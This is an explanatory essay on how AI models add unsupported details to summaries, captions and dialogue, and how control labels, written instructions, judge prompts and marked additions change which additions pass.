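The entailment classifier that Roit and colleagues used was more lenient, apparently by accident. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the "Irish Ambassador," although the article didn't mention his job. The researchers say that the title was true but that the model shouldn't have added it. Human raters marked such additions as unsupported, but the classifier accepted most of them, perhaps because it drew on background knowledge. A reward like that can't reliably separate true titles from plausible false ones. Even this title may mislead, if he was the Kevin O'Malley who served as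 the United States' ambassador to Ireland from 2014 to 2017.

The precision reward for captions comes closer to measuring what readers would accept, because the models that check each piece of a caption can use general knowledge. For example, they could accept "Blackberry" based on the shape of a phone. But as in DCScore, a yes-or-no check is poorly suited to a remark such as "The scene feels lonely," which the richness reward counts as one more piece.

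Zhang and colleagues did specify which additions they wanted when they instructed GPT-4o to draft their first training captions. The captions had to name things that were recognizable in the picture, such as the Eiffel Tower, but leave out comments such as "gives a sense of tranquility." They could use names from the picture's title only if the picture supported them. People then checked the drafts for errors. The instructions separate useful knowledge from guesses and mood, but they are the same for every caption, and a reader who wanted the atmosphere of a painting would need different instructions.

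For alt text, Fu and colleagues gave the model the post as well as the picture, which made some outside knowledge part of the source. A caption can then use a name from the post without inventing anything. But they also replaced people's names in the training data with a placeholder, because recognizing faces was outside the scope of their study. Blind and low-vision readers usually want to know who is in a picture, so a model trained on this data has less chance to learn one of the additions those readers would find most useful.

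## How can a system be told which additions are wanted?

Training usually builds one rule about additions into a model, but news summaries and stories need different rules. In 2020 and 2021, researchers trained models to respond to labels that set the rule. Users of current models mostly have to describe the rule in words.

### Labels learned in training

*Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) uses WikiBio, a dataset that pairs tables of facts about people with sentences from their Wikipedia biographies. Earlier research had found that 62% of the sentences contained information missing from the table. A model trained on such pairs learns to add unsupported information, but Filippova didn't want to discard most of the data. Training on only the cleanest 20% of the examples made the model leave out more of the table's content.

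Filippova scored each example for unsupported content and sorted the examples into five groups by score. During training, Filippova put the group's label in front of each table so the model could learn what the labels meant. To get a sentence with little unsupported content from the trained model, Filippova supplied the label for the lowest-scoring group.

One version of the score was simply the share of the sentence's words that didn't appear in the table. The other compared two models, one that saw the table and one that didn't:

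score = words that the first model fails to predict and the second finds more likely / all words

For example, a table might list Jane Doe's profession but not her nationality, and the sentence might be "Jane Doe is a French writer." After "is a," the model with the table gives "writer" a high probability. The model without the table gives any nationality a small probability, so it rates "French" as more likely than the first model does. If no other word meets both conditions, the score is 1/6.

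People then rated 200 outputs from each system. They often chose "mostly faithful" for reasonable inferences, such as calling someone French because the table gave Paris as the birthplace.

| Training | Faithful | Mostly faithful | Table cells covered, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 51% | 16% | 4.5 |
| Labels from word overlap | 76% | 6% | 4.3 |
| Labels from the two models | 66% | 14% | 4.5 |

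Both kinds of label made the sentences much more faithful, and the second did so without any loss of coverage. They also seem to have removed different kinds of additions. The word-overlap labels left few borderline inferences, probably because an inference uses words that aren't in the table, while the other labels left nearly as many as before. The way a researcher scores the training data therefore affects which additions the model later treats as unwanted. *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) applies the same idea to text written from networks of facts, using an automatic faithfulness measure to assign the labels.

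Conversation needs more than one label, because a reply can depart from its source in several ways. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) used conversations in which one speaker could read Wikipedia passages. That speaker used the first person in 44% of replies, and an entailment classifier judged that only 23% of the replies followed from the passage. The researchers labeled every reply for first-person wording, for how many of its words came from the passage, and for whether it followed from the passage. They trained a model on the labeled replies and set all three labels to their strictest values when it generated new ones.

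Raters scored 100 replies from each version of T5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The last two rows show results with an added filter, where the model generated replies up to ten times until one passed all three checks.

| Version | Faithfulness | Objectivity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 3.66 | 2.82 | 4.84 |
| Labels | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.66 |
| Filter only | 4.14 | 3.82 | 4.77 |
| Labels and filter | 4.42 | 4.30 | 4.82 |

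The labels make responses slightly less relevant. In one conversation, someone with no sense of balance remarked that even riding a bike was hard. A GPT-2 model with the labels answered that unicycles "have also been used in activities similar to mountain biking or trials." The source fully supports this answer, but it is an odd reply to someone who finds riding a bike hard.

These labels mostly control how much a model adds. A higher setting on Filippova's scale brings more unsupported content, whether helpful explanations or wrong birthplaces. A developer could train a separate label for each kind of addition, but someone would first have to sort thousands of examples by kind, which annotators have found hard to do consistently.

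### "Use only the text"

A written instruction can specify any kind of addition without retraining the model. The usual instruction bans outside information, but models don't always follow it. GPT-5 drew on outside knowledge in some sentences when Ding and colleagues told it to use only the passage. A ban can also rule out too much, as when Zahraei and colleagues' instruction stopped Gemma 3 12B from adding separate notes of disagreement.

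One problem with "only the text" is that it doesn't define where the text ends. A golf fan thinks an article about green jackets is already about the Masters, and a model trained on a lot of golf reporting may make the same connection. Naming the additions is probably clearer. For the library story, someone could write, "Explain any terms a newcomer might not know. Don't add names, places, dates, numbers or motives." This permits a sentence on what a council is and rules out naming Springfield. Whiteboard's fact sheets set limits in much the same way, and its support check scores stories against them.

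### Saying what may vary

The evidence that specific instructions help is better when someone wants several versions of an answer. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue that variety is useful only if a user would find the differences meaningful, which depends on the task. They describe eight kinds of task, including these five.

| Task | Example | Useful variety |
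|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Different correct answers |
| A problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Different methods, same answer |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Different factual perspectives |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Different tone, genre, structure and so on |

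The other three are random choices, open-ended design problems, and requests for advice or opinions.

Their method first asks the model what kind of task it has, then adds an instruction describing the kind of variety that suits the task. They compared this with earlier prompts that just asked for "different" or "diverse" responses, collecting five responses each time. On questions with one correct answer, the general prompts produced about two different answers on average, so at least one had to be wrong. With the specific instruction, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet consistently gave a single answer. That answer could still be wrong, but accuracy often held steady and sometimes improved. On mathematics problems, the specific instruction produced two or three different methods, which the general prompts failed to do.

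Eleven people judged whether pairs of responses were meaningfully different, without seeing the eight categories. Judge models that were given the categories had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority judgment, compared with 0.78 for a standard measure of semantic diversity. Some of the responses came from prompts based on the same categories, which could have made the differences easier to recognize.

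None of the eight categories covers summaries or captions. A summary is perhaps closest to the mathematics problem, since the facts must stay the same while the presentation changes, but it also resembles the encyclopedia question, because a writer may choose which facts to mention. Someone who wants three versions of the library story could ask the model to vary the wording, tone and choice of facts, but to keep the vote, day and street as the source gives them.

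Leaving the model to identify the task is riskier. Commercial models chose the right category about 85% of the time, and open models about half the time. If a model mistook the library summary for creative writing, it would receive an instruction to vary creative elements and might set one version in Springfield and the next in Dayton.

### How a judge's wording moves the boundary

The wording matters just as much when a model is judging text. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, needed a judge that could reward a small model for factual writing during its early training. The small model had to continue a document, not summarize it. They tried several versions of the judge's instructions on 200 passages. Each passage had its original continuation, usually written by a person, and another written by a model. The table shows how often GPT-4o, as the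 judge, found a "definite hallucination" when it saw only the passage and one continuation.

| Version | What counts as a hallucination | Model's text | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything that doesn't follow from the passage or is implausible given it | 90.5% | 39.5% |
| 2 | Only false, self-contradictory or implausible statements; general knowledge allowed | 71.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | Only clearly false or impossible statements; small inventions are at most "possible" hallucinations | 52.0% | 1.5% |
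| 4 | As in 3, and the judge also ignores style and odd but plausible events | 43.4% | 2.0% |

The researchers tried a fifth, even more lenient version only in a second test, where the judge could also see the original continuation. This version told the judge to lean toward "no hallucination" when unsure. In that test, GPT-4o found definite hallucinations in 94.4% of the model's continuations under version 1 and 44.2% under version 5.

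The last column shows that the rate of definite hallucination in the original text fell from 39.5% to 2.0% as the rule changed, although nobody had changed the text. A document normally adds new information as it continues, and version 1 counts much of that as a fault, just as the strict definition did with the BBC journalists' sentences.

Much of the apparent leniency in versions 3 and 4 comes from relabelling definite hallucinations as "possible" ones. Between versions 2 and 4, definite hallucinations in the model's text fell from 71.0% to 43.4%, but the share with no hallucination hardly changed, from 18.5% to 18.2%.

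Judges also differ in how they apply the same rule. Under version 1, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, flagged definite hallucinations in 53.0% of the original texts, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model flagged them in 10.8%. Changing the judge can therefore affect the results as much as rewriting its instructions.

The next table applies four of the rules to sentences that might follow the report of the council's 7–4 vote. The verdicts come from reading the rules literally, not from running a judge.

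| Added sentence | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Public libraries lend books." | Could go either way | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "It is a heartbreaking loss for the neighborhood." | Probably flagged | Passes | Passes or "possible" | Passes |
| "The library is in Springfield." | Flagged | Passes | "Possible" | Probably passes |
| "The vote was 6 to 5." | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

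Version 2 is supposed to be stricter than version 4, yet it allows Springfield because the city is plausible and the judge cannot tell that it's wrong. A rule that counts only false or implausible statements will miss most plausible inventions, which are the ones a reader of a summary is least likely to catch.

Tan and colleagues chose version 4 for training, with a reward of 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. They thought that versions 1 and 2 would penalize legitimate creative writing and that version 5 could miss subtle errors. Their choice is sensible for a model that learns from stories and web pages as well as reference works. A judge of news summaries needs a rule that is in none of the versions. It should accept an explanation of something the source mentions but flag any new fact about the case, so it would accept "Public libraries lend books"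 but flag the mention of Springfield.

### What developers' published rules cover

Most people never write detailed instructions, so much depends on how a company wants its model to fill the gaps. OpenAI describes what it wants in its Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the foundation of the new version is "faithfulness to human intent." This differs from faithfulness to a source. If someone asks for a story about the woman at the bus stop, a model that gives her an angry sister is faithful to the request, although nothing in the picture suggests she has one.

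The Spec also calls for honesty, including about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. An unmarked guess at the library's city would seem to break this rule. The rule doesn't determine whether Mr Juncker's title belongs in the summary, because adding a correct title wouldn't break it.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about requests that leave something unsaid. The passage warns against following instructions only literally, and against the opposite mistake, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." In OpenAI's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can say so, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already changed their mind. Similarly, a model that expects readers to wonder where the library is could tell the user that the article doesn't name the city, and let the user supply it.

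Mowshowitz also describes advice that the model should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. It should use what it knows from earlier conversations, but not let this override the details of the current request. If a user's last five requests were for playful captions, the model has reason to make the sixth playful too, unless the user has asked for a plain one.

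Many of the Spec's rules are defaults. Users and developers could already override some of them in the previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), and Mowshowitz reports that the weakest defaults in the new version can give way without an explicit instruction. A request for a short story should therefore be enough to permit invented details.

Rules about transforming supplied text may not cover what a model can add to it. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, summarizes an earlier version of the spec that let the model transform some kinds of restricted content, such as sensitive personal data, if the user had provided it. That rule covers whether the model may summarize a private letter, but not whether the summary may explain who the letter's author is.

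OpenAI deliberately leaves cases like this to the model's judgment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that models need good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. OpenAI has also retired much of its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He contrasts the Spec, which still relies on principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. A character-based approach presumably leaves even more of these small decisions to the model.

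Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec."

### Marking additions for the reader

A model could keep a useful addition but mark it as not coming from the source, perhaps with a word in front of the sentence, a different typeface or a separate note.

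| Mark | Example | Use in a news summary |
|---|---|---|
| Background | "A council is an elected body that makes local decisions." | Helps newcomers without attributing the explanation to the reporter |
| Inference | "The council may have wanted to save money." | Acceptable if the reader wants interpretation |
| Invention | "The library is in Springfield." | None; the model should delete it |

Marking additions is most useful for background information, because the only harm in a true and relevant addition is that readers may think it came from the source. Marking an invention in a summary is of little use, because a model that recognizes the invention can leave it out. In a story based on a photograph, marks would help readers who want to know which details are real.

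All this depends on the model recognizing its own additions. Tan and colleagues provide some evidence that training can improve a related skill. They trained Qwen3-4B to solve mathematics problems and then, after each solution, to criticize its own work and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. The reward for the estimate was:

reward = 1 − (estimated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is wrong, an estimate of 0.9 scores 0.19 and an estimate of 0.1 scores 0.99, so the model gets a higher score for expressing doubt.

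They then measured how often a correct answer received a higher estimate than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 84% after this training, compared with 61% for a model trained only on solving the problems. Even after this training, the model was better at accepting its correct answers than at rejecting its wrong ones.

The model could also sometimes detect that a problem lacked the information needed for an answer, although it was trained only on problems with answers. One problem stated that nine of Haley's trees had died in a typhoon and asked how many more had died than survived, without giving the number she started with. The model answered nine by assuming that none had survived, then flagged that assumption as unsupported and gave its answer a probability of 0.1. Naming Springfield is the same kind of mistake, since the model fills a gap in the source to complete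 its answer. The tests didn't include summaries or captions, where a model would have to check many claims instead of one answer.

It is less clear whether readers would notice the marks. The closest evidence comes from a tool by Chen, Iyer and Pavel that helped blind and low-vision people find unreliable claims by showing where several image descriptions disagreed. But competing versions of a detail give a reader more information than the word "inference" does, and the study had few participants, who were testing a tool designed to draw attention to such claims. Someone skimming a news digest may pay much less attention.

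Marking additions could also lower a system's faithfulness score. A detector that compares each sentence with the source will flag a background note even if it is marked, and SHEEP's annotators ignore the hedge "it might be" and judge the claim that follows. Developers who want models to mark their additions will need measures that reward marking.

### "Describe this photo for my newsletter"

Suppose an editor sends a model the photograph of the woman at the bus stop with only this request. The editor might want a caption, alt text for blind subscribers or a few lines to set a mood. Their newsletter could be about rural transport or short fiction.

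| Response | What the editor receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Is this a caption for a news item, alt text or something more imaginative?" | The editor has to answer before getting anything useful |
| Stay literal | "A woman in a blue coat waits with a suitcase at a bus stop beside an empty road." | May be too plain |
| Offer two versions | The sentence above, and "One suitcase, an empty road and no bus in sight." | More to read, and one version will go to waste |

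The literal description is usually a better starting point than the question. If it's right, the editor is finished, and if it's too plain, asking for something livelier takes about as much effort as answering the question would have. A question is worth the delay when the answer would change the facts, for example if the newsletter has to name the woman or say where the stop is. The picture doesn't show either, so only the editor can supply them.

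Offering two versions suits this request even better, because both are short and the editor can compare them at a glance. For a 2,000-word report, reading a second version would take longer than answering a question. The second caption is livelier because of its rhythm and choice of details, and it adds no facts about the woman.

The model could have written the second version as a short story, in which she has quarreled with her sister and told nobody where she is going, and labeled it as invented. But if the editor copies only the story into the newsletter, subscribers won't see the label and could take the quarrel for a fact about a real person. The model should therefore offer the invented version only if the editor asks for fiction, or put the label inside the story, with an opening such as "Imagine that she has quarreled with her sister."
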